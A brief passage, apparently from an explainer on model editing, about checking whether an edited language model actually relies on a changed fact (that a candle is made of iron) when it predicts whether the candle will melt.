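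As with input edits, it helps to ask the edited model what the candle is made of. If it answers "iron" but still predicts that the candle will melt, that is much better evidence that it answers the deck question without using the material. However, the model might still use a different copy of the material information for each question.
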